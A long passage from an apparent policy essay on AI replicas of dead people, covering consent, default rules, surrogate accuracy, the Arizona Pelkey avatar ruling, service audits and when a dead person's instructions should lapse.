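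These models are old, and the researchers chose mostly models with little training beyond reading large amounts of text, because the judges had argued that such reading is enough. Newer systems do better. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes the most advanced commercial models as less sensitive to the framing of a prompt than smaller ones, though they can still give an implausible answer when they have to say yes or no.

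Arbel and Hoffman think critics have exaggerated how much rewording a question changes a model's answer. They reanalyzed an experiment by the law professor Jonathan Choi, who had put five disputed legal questions to models in 2,000 wordings each. By their calculation, GPT-4.1's verdict changed in at most 3 percent of the wordings for two of the questions, 2 to 9 percent for a third, and 28 to 52 percent for the other two. They also note that the people in Choi's study disagreed with one another about as much as the models varied. So the instability is concentrated in questions that are contested anyway. A system can therefore reword a question itself and treat a changed answer as a warning that the question is contested.

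A provider can also reduce the disagreement by choosing a method of interpretation in advance. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had a panel of models judge whether AI behavior complied with written rules in 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations. The models agreed more often when the prompt told them how to interpret a rule, much as a court might decide to follow the rule's text or purpose, and when the researchers had first rewritten the ambiguous rules. But a panel can agree on a wrong answer. All six of Arbel and Hoffman's models got the same five of 119 contracts wrong, and an exploratory check found that all five contained a clause that reversed the usual rule.

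Nobody can rewrite the woman's letter now, but people writing their own can use the same method. Before signing, they could consider the five requests and write down their answer to each, with the reason for it. ElderLawAnswers recommends explicitly granting or denying permission for "synthetic media generation" or "AI persona replication". These phrases are more precise than "bring me back", but they will date too, and a plain reason such as "I don't want anyone hearing things I never said" will probably outlast them.

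### When a system should ask a person

Asking about every request would make the system useless, and most requests don't require it. A system can clean up the mountaineer's cassettes and refuse the film without asking anyone, because in each case the instruction's words, its purpose and the prediction of what the mountaineer would have wanted lead to the same answer.

It should ask when they give different answers, as they do for the cloned voice. It should also ask when rewording the question changes its answer, and the rewordings it tries should include some that favor the side opposing the customer. With GPT-4 and all nine of Purushothama's versions, that rule would have sent 133 of the 138 disputes to a person, so it is practical only with models whose answers change less with the wording. A system should never rely on a prediction alone to permit what the words forbid. If it predicts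 that the mountaineer had changed his mind, it should ask somebody who knew him and refuse the chatbot in the meantime.

It also makes sense to ask a person when the answer depends on a fact the system lacks, such as whether there was a later note. Arbel and Hoffman's results suggest that people aren't better readers than models, so passing the file to a stranger in customer support may achieve very little. A person is worth asking if they know something the system doesn't or if the writer gave them the authority to decide.

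The person to ask about the woman's letter is her sister, if the woman named her. By the letter's wording, a chatbot that writes as the woman is an AI version of her, so the provider should refuse the upload. If the partner insists that she meant only videos, the provider should ask the sister what upset the woman about the videos before it processes any of the messages. It shouldn't ask the partner to settle the question, since he wants the chatbot, or ask a chatbot of her. If she named nobody, the provider still has her written instruction, which is more guidance than it would have if she had left none.

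## What to do when the dead left no instruction

Suppose the woman never wrote her letter, and her partner uploads the same ten years of messages. Most cases will be like this, because few people record any wishes about their accounts, let alone about replicas. The outcome then depends on the default rule for people who left no instruction.

Property law has long had a default for people who die without a will. It divides the estate among the spouse, children and other relatives, roughly as lawmakers think most people would want. A default for replicas could be opt-in (none without consent), opt-out (allowed unless refused) or based on use. A use-based default would allow some uses, such as a chatbot for the family, and forbid others, such as advertising, unless the person said otherwise.

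Most private people are already subject to something like the opt-out rule, but even a refusal often has no effect because few laws cover text-only chatbots.

### How many people each rule gets wrong

Survey figures allow a rough count of the mistakes a rule would make. Suppose 1,000 people died without leaving an instruction and wanted what survey respondents say they want. For each person, a relative asks for a private chatbot and a company asks to use the person's replica commercially. A rule makes a mistake when it allows a replica the person would have refused or blocks one the person would have accepted.

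For the family chatbot, the closest match is Trust & Will's American survey, in which 16 percent would be comfortable with a replica, 24 percent would consider one and 47 percent found the idea unsettling. Counting the first two groups as acceptances and the third as refusals gives about 400 acceptances and 470 refusals per 1,000 people, with the remaining 130 left out. For commercial use, *Towards Post-mortem Data Management Principles for Generative AI* (2025) cites the Japanese survey, in which about 20 percent would allow it if they received payment while alive. That gives 200 acceptances per 1,000 people, with the other 800 counted as refusals.

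| Default rule | Mistakes about the family chatbot | Mistakes about commercial use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 400 blocked against their wishes | 200 blocked against their wishes | 600 |
| Opt-out | 470 copied against their wishes | 800 copied against their wishes | 1,270 |
| Use-based | 470 copied against their wishes | 200 blocked against their wishes | 670 |

The opt-out rule does badly mainly because of commercial use, and 800 is probably too low, since nobody paid the people in this example. Payment during life doesn't settle the matter either. Meta's Project Warhol has paid people to record their facial expressions, speech and small talk for realistic avatars. *Towards Post-mortem Data Management Principles for Generative AI* warns that such avatars may last indefinitely, so someone can agree to the recording without having thought about death.

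The opt-in and use-based rules differ only over the family chatbot, and which one makes fewer mistakes there depends on which survey is right. If the shares from the Catherine experiment are right, the opt-in rule makes about 280 mistakes and the use-based rule about 590. If 60 percent of people would accept a family chatbot and 40 percent would refuse, the use-based rule makes 400 mistakes and the opt-in rule 600.

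The count also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which few people would accept. With that 60–40 split, anyone who thinks copying a person against her wishes is more than one and a half times as bad as blocking a replica she would have accepted would still prefer the opt-in rule. Someone who thinks we owe the dead respect could easily hold that view, because the blocked replica is mostly the partner's loss. A hedonist would say that neither mistake harms the dead person and would choose whichever rule is better for the living.

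Most of these mistakes would never happen, because nobody would ask for the replica. In the Ontario survey, 6 percent wanted to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one. If relatives asked at that rate regardless of what the dead person wanted, the opt-out and use-based rules would each produce about 28 family chatbots per 1,000 deaths that the dead person would not have wanted, and the opt-in rule would block about 24 that the dead person would have welcomed.

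An opt-in rule gives companies that want customers, and couples who like the idea, a reason to raise the subject while everyone is alive. The table leaves out this advantage. Under an opt-out rule, the company does better if the subject never comes up. But an opt-in rule disadvantages people who die suddenly and young, because they have had little occasion to agree to anything.

### Arbel and Lopez's proposal

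*Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* (2025), by University of Alabama law professors Yonathan Arbel and Alberto Lopez, makes the most developed case for a use-based rule. It starts from an inequality between celebrities and ordinary people. Celebrities can rely on likeness laws and, like Robin Williams, pay for a specially drafted estate plan. Ordinary people also leave enough data for a convincing imitation, but most of them have neither protection.

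In a nationwide survey by Arbel and Lopez, respondents broadly supported memorial and educational uses that the family controls, but overwhelmingly rejected commercial and political uses, even by relatives. That rejection matters because heirs generally control the likeness rights, and most respondents would not want a widow to license her husband's replica for an advertisement.

One proposal is for probate courts, which handle wills and estates, to adopt a rebuttable presumption. If a person left no instructions, the court would assume they permitted their family to use their digital remains for memorials and education, but for nothing else. Anyone who disagreed could try to prove what the person had wanted, but only explicit consent would allow other uses. A daughter could have a chatbot of her mother tell the grandchildren about her childhood, but could not have it endorse a political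 candidate unless the mother had explicitly agreed to that.

Judges could adopt this presumption without waiting for a legislature, and they could revise it as opinion changes. Arbel and Lopez present it as a middle path between banning replicas and leaving them to the market. A provider could also adopt it as a policy immediately.

A presumption in probate court would seldom affect the partner, however, because he uploads the messages at home, perhaps before anyone has opened an estate, and many small estates never come before a judge. Courts could handle a dispute over a public replica or a valuable archive, but the proposal would work for private chatbots only if providers followed it.

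Memorial uses are also hard to separate from commercial ones. The partner's chatbot is a memorial to him, but the company is selling a product and may also train its models on the messages. A memorial video becomes commercial if the family posts it on a channel that carries advertisements. "Memorial use" also ranges from an animated photograph at a funeral to a chatbot that says good night for ten years. Someone can support the first and dislike the second, so broad support for memorials is weak evidence of support for deadbots. This may be why the results of the Alabama survey look so much more favorable than those of the Catherine experiment, which was about an android.

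### Whether a majority can answer for one person

Even a perfect survey would not answer the objection in principle that predicting a person's wishes is different from having their permission. If 70 percent of people would accept a family chatbot, a provider that builds one of a woman who said nothing is acting without her permission, on a guess that is right 70 percent of the time.

A defender can reply that every rule for people who left no instruction relies on a guess, including the opt-in rule, which relies on the guess that she would have said no. Inheritance law has relied on such guesses for centuries. When a man dies without a will and his brother inherits a share of the estate, nobody claims that the man consented, but few people think the law wronged him by following what most people want.

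When someone dies without a will, the law has to guess what they wanted because the estate must go to somebody, but nobody has to make a replica. Organ donation is a closer comparison because it is also optional. England has presumed since 2020 that most adults consent to donation, although doctors still talk to the family first. The presumption is justified because a stranger may die without the organ. A chatbot may comfort someone who is grieving, but that is a much weaker reason to act without knowing what the dead person wanted.

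There is also a case against protecting people who left no instruction too strongly. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, an article in the California Law Review, argues for a right to prevent unauthorized reanimation, but one narrower than the rights of living people, so that it yields to the critical interests of the living when necessary. On this view, the law should not simply copy the rules about living people's privacy, because the dead are fundamentally different from the living. An opt-in rule for every use would probably be too strict by this standard, because it would forbid a historian's search tool as well as a singing hologram.

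Providers could keep most of Arbel and Lopez's presumption but change one boundary. They would still refuse commercial and political uses without consent, and let relatives replay recordings and search letters. For a generative chatbot, they would ask for some sign that the dead person would have accepted it. Even a text message saying "make a bot of me when I'm gone, I'd be hilarious" would be enough, if it seemed to be more than a joke.

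This would probably have stopped Joshua Barbeau, who had no such sign from Jessica Pereira, and denied him conversations that comforted him. Someone who finds that loss too great could reasonably prefer Arbel and Lopez's version, given how divided the surveys are. The stricter version is safer mainly because a provider can reverse a refusal if the partner finds an old message, but it can't undo months of conversation.

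### How often relatives guess right

A default rule treats everyone who left no instruction alike, but the partner knew this woman. Doctors ask surrogates to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment, and researchers have studied how well surrogates do this.

In the standard review, *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and two colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in an imagined illness and their surrogates separately predicted the answer. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and more than 19,000 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 58 percent for scenarios involving dementia or a stroke. It was no higher when patients had chosen their own surrogates or had discussed their wishes with them beforehand.

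Nobody knows whether relatives guess as well about chatbots, but the figure suggests how reliable a sincere assurance might be. If 100 people with a view about being resurrected digitally divided as in the Catherine experiment, 32 would agree and 68 would refuse. If relatives are right 68 percent of the time about both groups, they will correctly say yes for about 22 of the 32 who would have agreed, and wrongly say yes for about 22 of the 68 who would have refused. Half of the yes answers would be false. With Trust & Will's more favorable shares, about a third would be.

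A provider that assumed everyone would refuse would be right about 68 of the same 100 people, exactly as often as the relatives were.

The calculation also favors the partner by assuming that his errors fall evenly on both sides. He wants the chatbot, so he is more likely to err towards yes. He may still be honest, and he may well know things that nobody else does. A provider would learn more by asking what she said or did that makes him think she wouldn't have minded than by asking whether she would have. "She loved talking to the chatbot we made of her grandfather" is useful evidence, while "She'd have wanted me to be happy" is probably true but tells the provider very little about her view of chatbots.

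### Predicting the answer with AI

Some researchers think that software could guess patients' wishes better than relatives can. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) describes a hypothetical app, Caredecider. Patients enter basic facts about themselves, and the app infers their wishes from those of similar patients. In the paper's example, a patient says that she is strongly religious. Because 97 percent of other strongly religious patients in the database want life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances, the app infers that she does too. A more advanced version would use a model trained on past care decisions and ask each new user the extra questions that would reveal the most about them.

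This still infers one person's wishes from what most people in a group want, although the group is more carefully chosen. In 2024 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized patient preference predictor, a language model trained further on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, together with medical records and past treatment decisions. When the patient could no longer decide, the surrogate and doctors could consult the model's estimate of what the patient would want. A deadbot is built in much the same way, but it is used for conversation instead of questions about treatment.

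Tests of whether models can predict a person's preferences have given mixed results. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave language models a short description of a user and asked them to judge what that user would prefer. The models' agreement with the users' own answers was low and inconsistent. When the models could report how certain they were, they did about as well as strangers who made the same judgments, and better than them on the cases where the models were most confident. This suggests using such a predictor only when it is confident. The study compared the models only with strangers, though, so it doesn't show whether they would do as well as the partner.

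*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a small pilot study of language models in medicine, found that models differ in the values they favor by default and in how much a patient's stated preferences change their advice. If models used for replicas differ in the same way, the answer about a woman who left no instruction could depend on which model the provider licensed.

Newer models are probably better at these tasks than the ones Dong and colleagues tested, but a better model cannot recover an opinion that the person never formed or never hinted at. Ten years of messages to a partner are mostly about things like dinner and trains. A model can infer from them that the sender was private and disliked fuss, and then guess whether she would have accepted a chatbot. Researchers could test such guesses by asking living volunteers whether they would accept one, hiding the answers, and having both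 a model and the volunteers' partners predict them. A provider could then compare the accuracy of these predictions with that of assuming everyone refuses.

Even a very accurate prediction of a dead person's wishes is only evidence of what she wanted, not her consent. For people who think a refusal counts because it was hers to make, correctly predicting that she would have said yes doesn't change the fact that she never said it. Predictions can still have value, since relatives' guesses aren't consent either, and an opt-in rule that accepts some signs short of a signature already relies on evidence.

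### Why asking the deadbot is circular

Suppose the partner builds the chatbot first and asks it whether she would have agreed. It replies, in her style, that of course she would and he worries too much.

The chatbot's yes counts as her permission only if she had authorized it to speak for her, and that is what the partner is asking. However well it imitates her, its yes cannot establish that authority. Similarly, under the law of agency, a person who claims to act for someone else cannot prove it merely by saying so. There has to be something from the person they claim to represent.

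The partner might instead treat the chatbot's reply as a prediction, made by software that has read her messages. That isn't circular in itself, since the personalized predictor works in a similar way. But a chatbot that plays her is poorly suited to this. The provider has probably tuned it to be warm and keep the conversation going, and he can ask again until he likes the answer. The program is also already speaking as her when he asks. A no would make sense only if she had refused to have the conversation, so a yes is the most likely way for it to continue.

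A no from the chatbot would have no more authority than a yes, but a partner who heard it might reasonably stop. It would at least suggest that her messages pointed towards a no, even with everything else pushing the chatbot towards a yes.

### The avatar of Christopher Pelkey

The Arizona courts have examined a case in which an AI avatar of a dead man, Christopher Pelkey, spoke words that a relative guessed he would say. A first jury found Gabriel Horcasitas guilty of killing Pelkey, but the verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At his sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which the avatar addressed the judge. Wales wrote the avatar's words. Her husband made the video, according to KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case*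 (2026).

Nobody has reported that Pelkey left any wish about AI, so Wales had to rely on her own judgment of him, and she seems to have been conscientious. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) describes a Harvard panel in October 2026 where Wales explained that she had left out anything she wasn't sure he would say. She wanted the maximum sentence herself, but she did not make the avatar ask for it. She also did not have it forgive Horcasitas, because she did not know whether her brother would have.

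The script had the avatar say that he believed in forgiveness "and in God who forgives", and that in another life the two men could have been friends. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal ruling at length, reports that the judge, Todd Lang, called the video genuine, spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" and remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. So Lang missed the distinction that Wales had carefully drawn for him, and took her silence about the sentence as her brother's choice. He then imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available and more than the prosecutors had requested.

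Horcasitas appealed. The state and the victim's family answered that the video was clearly credited as the sister's work and was no different from other videos that courts see at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also argued that the words were reliable because Wales had been close to her brother, she believed he would have said them, and they were consistent with a statement he had written, which another brother read in court. Relatives can seldom make a much stronger case for substituted judgment.

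On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, explains that the court accepted the genuine footage in the video but objected to presenting a sister's imagined statements as if they came directly from the victim. The avatar had introduced itself as an AI recreation but also called itself a true representation of Pelkey, and the judges wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error." They thought the video erased the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed he would have said and his own voice.

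The video seemed to forgive Horcasitas, so it is odd that it was unfair to him. The court conceded that it could not tell exactly how the video had affected his sentence. He had not objected at the time, so the judges could intervene only for an error serious enough to make the hearing fundamentally unfair. They found such an error because there was no question that the video had played some part in the sentence. The ruling concerns a criminal sentence and doesn't govern what a family does at home, but it is a published decision, and its reasoning about attribution fits the partner's chatbot well.

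Arbel and Lopez's presumption would probably have ruled out the video too. Without explicit consent, it allows only memorial and educational uses, and the relatives who made the video did so to influence a judge. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist on the Harvard panel, had a simpler objection to scripting the dead, which was that "nobody is ever completely predictable," however sure the writer is.

Lang will preside again at the new sentencing, but the court had not set a date when Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reported on the ruling in October. Wales told Gault that she intends to attend and, if necessary, to read aloud the words she wrote for the avatar, which were her guess at what her brother would have said.

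## When the living object, and when an instruction should lapse

Survivors can object even to a clear instruction. The woman with the letter forbade a chatbot that her partner wants, and someone else might order a replica that his son doesn't want to hear from. Honoring the first instruction denies the partner something, while honoring the second forces something on the son, so the two conflicts may need different rules.

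### A ban that a mourner wants lifted

The partner can argue that he is the one suffering and that a few months with a chatbot would help him. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct evidence. In the study, 16 bereaved adults chatted with two AI versions of someone they had lost. One version spoke as the dead person, and the other talked about the person, like a family archivist. Each conversation lasted about 20 minutes. Behind the scenes, a researcher passed the messages to GPT-4 along with the participant's description of the dead person, and lightly edited the replies.

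Participants mostly found the first-person version more vivid, and several found it comforting. One woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Many also worried about the effects of regular use, usually on other people rather than themselves. One feared that her brother could become addicted, because he was still asking how the woman they had lost could have done this to him, and no answer would ever satisfy him.

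This is weak evidence of lasting benefit. All the participants were willing to talk to an AI version of the dead person, they did so in a single session, and the study didn't compare this with rereading old messages or talking to a friend. The paper is also inconsistent about whom some of them had lost. Depending on the passage, the woman who found closure had lost her grandmother, her mother or her sister. The paper doesn't report that any of the dead had refused to be recreated, so it can't show how comforting a chatbot is to someone who knows the dead person had refused.

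The partner would therefore give up something of uncertain value, and he could still mourn in most of the ways people always have, such as rereading her messages, talking about her and imagining what she would say. That seems enough reason to follow the letter in ordinary cases.

A provider might suggest a compromise, such as a chatbot that only talks *about* her. The study gives some reason to doubt this would work. Several participants started calling the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself as speaking about their relative. They also cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate. One man lost interest after a greeting his stepfather would never have used, even though the chatbot got the stepfather's background right. A chatbot with her tone and somebody else's opinions might therefore fully satisfy her partner, which gives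 her good reason to object to it.

*Postmortem Privacy*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, partly supports the partner. It suggests deferring to the living on grieving, and to the dead on commercial use and on whether their data is kept or erased. His chatbot involves all of these, since he is grieving and a company is selling him a product made from her messages. The best reason for deferring to mourners is that people need room to grieve in their own way, and her letter limits that very little.

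Some needs should outweigh a ban. Suppose a murdered woman had written that nobody may feed her emails to an AI system, and the police wanted to use one to search ten years of them for evidence against her killer. Other people's safety is at stake, and the search doesn't generate new statements in her name. But a need should outweigh the ban only if the forbidden use is the only way to meet it, which is rarely true of the needs that come from grief.

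### A replica that keeps writing

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) describes three fictional services that companies could already build, and how each might go wrong. In one scenario, Henry, who is 67 and dying, secretly uses a service called Stay to make a replica of himself so that his grandchildren can know him. He names his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, as users without asking them. A few days after the funeral, both get an email inviting them to talk to their father.

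Simon ignores it and receives a stream of reminders, some of them written by the replica. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first, but they later exhaust her, and she feels guilty about stopping. She asks the company to deactivate the replica, but the company refuses because Henry paid for twenty years in advance.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose a principle of mutual consent, under which the dead person and the people meant to talk to the replica must all agree. The company should ask those people before first contact, let them stop at any time, and never message them outside the service.

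This settles Simon's case. Henry could offer his son a conversation, but he had no authority to make Simon take part. Rebecca's request is harder because she wants to end something that other people might value. Henry made the replica for his grandchildren, and they haven't had a chance to decide whether they want it. Stay could stop all contact immediately, keep the replica in storage, and let the grandchildren choose when they are adults. If nobody wants it by then, the company can delete it.

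The company's legal excuse is also weak, because Henry's rights under the contract would probably have passed to his estate, so his executor could ask the company to stop. Michael Bommer's arrangement with Eternos seems to have avoided the problem. Shi and DiFranzo cite a German newspaper report that his replica would belong to his wife, Anett, who could decide whether to delete it.

Agreement between the dead person and a surviving partner may still not be enough. In another of the invented scenarios, a dying mother, Anna, and her husband prepare a replica of her for their eight-year-old son, Sam. It tells Sam that "Mom will always be there for you" and later describes an in-person meeting that will never happen. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would limit these services to adults. Their evidence is indirect, mainly research on how children bond with interactive toys such as Tamagotchis,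 but Sam can't judge the risk himself, so Anna's wish should wait until he can.

### Whether a ban should count for more than an order

There is a good case for giving a ban more weight than an order, because people can comply with a ban by doing nothing, while an order like Henry's needs somebody to put up with the result. The account of duties to the dead that rests on respect also favors bans, since it was largely up to the woman whether anyone imitates her, but it was never up to Henry what Simon reads in the morning.

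An opponent can point out that a ban may burden a survivor far more than an order does. Playing a recorded greeting at a funeral takes two minutes, while a partner denied a chatbot of the dead person may miss it every evening for years. And if the wrong is in going against what a person wanted, it shouldn't matter whether she wanted something done or prevented.

This objection shows that the wording of an instruction is a poor guide to whether it should stand. "Delete my message archive within a month" is an order, but it works much like a ban, because someone carries it out once and nobody has to live with a replica afterwards. What the instruction requires of a person who doesn't share the wish matters more. If it only stops him from imitating the dead person, it should normally stand. If it requires him to listen, reply, pay or keep working, he should be free to decline, and the task should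 then be offered to someone willing. A short, cheap task such as the funeral greeting deserves more effort to honor than a twenty-year subscription.

### What a relative can find out from 93 services

Simon or the woman's sister would need to know how to object. Shi and DiFranzo looked for that information in their audit of 93 services. They searched for services mostly in English, using fixed sets of search terms, app stores, directories and products that scholars had mentioned, and closed the list on April 30, 2026. Of these services, 53 represent dead people, 17 represent pets, and the other 23 are persona platforms, companion apps and tools for imitating voices or faces.

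One researcher read each service's public pages, such as its terms, privacy policy, help section and prices, and recorded what they disclosed. Information counted as "thin" if an outsider couldn't confidently work out the procedure because details were missing, ambiguous, generic or available only on request.

| Services for | Thin on consent or authority | Thin on objection or redress | Thin on deletion or export |
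|---|---|---|---|
| Dead people | 51 of 53 | 49 of 53 | 45 of 53 |
| Pets | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Other uses | 14 of 23 | 18 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| All | 82 of 93 | 82 of 93 | 77 of 93 |

Sixty-five services either took the uploader's word on the represented person's consent or left the matter unclear. Including services that gave too little information about disagreements between relatives or caregivers brings the total to 82. For objections, 52 services offered a general report form, 12 gave only an email address and 18 gave nothing. Only 11 described a clearer process for impersonation or removal.

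The standard for deletion and export was strict, so the 77 services that fell short of it did not all refuse to delete data. Deletion was unclear or absent at 24 services, and 25 offered no export, so at most 49 lacked one or the other altogether. At least 28 of the 77 must have offered something partial, such as deletion on request.

Shi and DiFranzo opened no accounts and sent no complaints, so some of these companies may handle disputes well in private. The sample also favors services with stable pages in English. When the researchers left out 20 services they were unsure about, the shares barely moved, with 64, 62 and 58 of the remaining 73 counting as thin. This checks the effect of poor documentation, but only one person did the coding, and a second might have drawn the line differently.

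Looking only at public pages is reasonable because a sister without an account can't count on seeing anything else. A fair procedure helps her little if she can't find it. The obvious next step, which the researchers also suggest, is to send companies standardized objections and record what happens.

### Relational authority

From this evidence and four well-known cases, Shi and DiFranzo argue that permission should not be treated as settled when someone uploads the data. They propose "relational authority" instead, in which the authority to make and control a replica is spread among the people it concerns, the records it draws on, the provider and the audience, and changes as the replica does. If somebody posted Bommer's replica online, for example, his agreement would cover less of what was happening, and more people would have grounds to object.

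The Chinese singer and actor Qiao Renliang died in 2016. In March 2024, strangers circulated AI videos of him greeting his fans. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the videos removed. A private replica might have affected only its maker, but publishing the videos also involved relatives, fans and platforms.

Shi and DiFranzo want providers to hear objections from anyone with a plausible connection, and to match the remedy to the complaint. Someone who appears in a shared photograph could have it removed. The provider could disable a disputed voice while checking who authorized it. The provider would have to keep the contested material, state its authority for the replica, and explain its decision.

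They refuse to give every claimant an equal veto because deleting a whole memorial can hurt the person who made it, just as leaving it up can hurt the person who objects, and a review can find a compromise. A veto would also hand the decision to whichever relative disliked the replica most. For example, a cousin who had not spoken to Bommer in years could have erased the replica he spent his last weeks making for his wife.

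The proposal addresses who should be heard more fully than who should win. When two good claims conflict, the provider still has to rank them, and it has a financial interest in keeping its customer. The dead person's own refusal should come first, ahead of any relative's preference. Standing would let the woman's sister present the letter, but it wouldn't help if the partner kept the chatbot private and the sister never heard about it.

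### Bartholomew's narrow right

Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, would give the dead much less. In *A Right to Be Left Dead*, he points out that the law already lets families sue over outrageous cruelty and estates sue over false endorsements. He sees a gap in entertainment, where a studio can build a new performance out of old ones, and proposes a tightly limited property right over such performances.

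People could abandon the right and let anyone recreate them. A performer might want her fans to use her image freely, or want her heirs to earn their own living. The right now arises automatically in many states, with no established way to give it up. Bartholomew suggests a public register, and perhaps a small annual fee that heirs could stop paying if the dead person had wanted the right to end.

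Bartholomew would have the right last twenty years, roughly one generation. He favors a short term because he thinks that culture renews itself when each generation reacts against the one before, and that heirs tend to approve only safe imitations of what the star already did. He still wants some protection, because otherwise companies would release replicas as soon as a death made the news. A short term also gives heirs a reason to collect and preserve recordings, and lets a studio finish a film after an actor dies during production, as happened with Paul Walker and *Furious 7*.

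Under Bartholomew's proposal, only people who had used their persona commercially while alive would keep rights to it after death. Everyone else's persona would enter the public domain when they die. He compares this to trademarks, which owners lose if they don't use them. He thinks the biggest advantage is that researchers could work with the faces and voices of the dead without paying fees or facing mass lawsuits.

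He admits that this conflicts with the wishes of people who wanted no commercial use, before or after death. He replies that the law usually recognizes the injury they fear only in the living.

### People who never sold their image

The woman never sold her image, so under this scheme she would have no right over replicas. Abandonment would work against her wishes, because it invites what she forbade. Bartholomew would also require platforms to give users a simple way to have their accounts deleted after death, even if the family wants the data. Haneman (2025), in *The Law of Digital Resurrection*, goes further and would replace control over the replica with a right to have the source data deleted. That could stop a company from using the woman's account, but it would do little about ten years of messages on her partner's phone unless the right also covered other people's copies.

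*Postmortem Privacy* responds to Bartholomew that "no such limits are justified." Celebrities' heirs can often use copyright and trademark law, while ordinary families have few alternatives. A commercial test also gives the least protection to people who avoided commerce on principle. In 1982, Georgia's highest court refused to apply such a test to Martin Luther King Jr. because it saw no reason to protect a civil rights leader less than a movie actress.

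The article would extend protection to everyone and let a dead person's wishes override those of relatives who want to make money. As an example of what can happen without these rules, it cites Bettie Page, a model famous for erotic photographs in the 1950s. She left modeling for religion and later tried to suppress some of her old films. A company with no connection to her now owns the rights to her name and likeness and markets her alongside sex toys.

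Both sides have a point, because they are largely discussing different rights. A right to earn money from performances can reasonably depend on having performed for money, and it can end after twenty years, but a right to refuse doesn't need to depend on paid performance. A woman who always refused to be photographed or filmed has made her wishes clearer than an actress who sold the use of her face to a perfume company. Limiting what a refusal forbids would address Bartholomew's worry about research better than limiting who may refuse.

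### When an instruction should lapse

The length of legal protection for the dead varies widely. *Postmortem Privacy* lists 50 years for American medical records and 72 for census answers, and notes that the census figure came from an arbitrary decision about which old records to open. It recommends basing the length of protection on its purpose. Germany does something like this. It protects commercial interests in a dead person's identity for up to ten years and the person's dignity for up to thirty, and its courts can shorten protection as memories of the person fade.

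Twenty years is too short for the woman's letter. If she died at 45 and her partner was 47, the ban would end when he was 67, and he could then build the chatbot she wrote the letter to prevent. Her reason for refusing concerned people who knew her, so the ban should last at least as long as any of them is alive. Chief Justice William Rehnquist set a similar condition for his papers at Stanford University, which open once every justice who served with him has died.

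A provider can't easily check whether any of a private woman's friends are still alive, so it would need a fixed term instead. About 70 or 80 years would cover nearly all the adults who knew her. That is longer than Germany's limit, but a ban on realistic imitation of one private person takes very little from later generations. Once it ends, providers should treat her like any other historical figure, which still doesn't allow anyone to pass off invented words as hers.

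Orders should lapse much sooner, usually when nobody wants the result. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest retiring deadbots automatically after a period without use, as Google does with inactive accounts. Stay should retire Henry's replica this way, after warning the family and giving the grandchildren a chance to use it.

Permissions can also lapse while people are still relying on them. In the third of the invented scenarios, Bianca makes a free chatbot of her grandmother Laura, who died before such services were well known. While Bianca is cooking Laura's carbonara, the chatbot recommends a delivery service. Bianca is disgusted and wants to say goodbye properly, but the app lets her delete only her own account. Even if Laura had agreed to a chatbot, her permission would not have covered one that advertises. A provider should treat a change like the introduction of advertising as the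 end of the old permission and, if anyone has the authority to give a new one, ask them for it.

### History, satire, journalism and research

Some uses should be free of the dead person's control from the start. American law generally doesn't let anyone sue for defaming the dead, partly so that later generations can revise their opinion of public figures. A historian should disregard an instruction that forbids criticizing the person who left it or publishing true facts about her.

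Relatives can misuse a dead person's supposed wishes too. In the 1890s, a group of women planned a statue of the philanthropist Mary Hamilton Schuyler for the Chicago World's Fair, next to one of the suffrage leader Susan B. Anthony. Schuyler's stepson, who was also her nephew, sued, claiming she was a retiring woman who would have hated it. People who had known her thought she would have liked the honor, and he turned out to know little about her work. New York's highest court ruled against him. *Postmortem Privacy* would require clear and convincing evidence from heirs who claim to know what a dead person wanted but have nothing in writing. That seems right for anyone trying to silence somebody else.

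Cases are harder when a historian or journalist wants the replica itself. A documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain used a synthetic copy of his voice for lines he had never spoken aloud, without telling the audience. The filmmakers could have shown the words on screen or had an actor read them. Respecting a ban on voice cloning would have removed a dramatic effect but no information. Most journalism can also convey its information without a replica, so a ban on replicas usually leaves reporters free to publish everything they know.

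Satire has a stronger case for imitating the dead, because it often relies on mimicry. If bans on imitation applied to satirists, politicians would sign them to prevent mockery. Instructions left by people who held power should therefore not prevent satire after their death, as long as the audience can tell that it is satire. A private person's refusal deserves more weight, because a realistic parody of someone the public never knew has little public purpose.

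Political speech by the bereaved is the most difficult case. In 2024, campaigners for gun control used AI to recreate the voices of children killed in shootings. Parents have a strong claim to speak about such a death, and the recreated voices gave the campaign much of its force. But if a teenager had written that nobody may clone his voice, the campaign should have respected that instruction, however good the cause, because his parents could make the same argument in their own voices.

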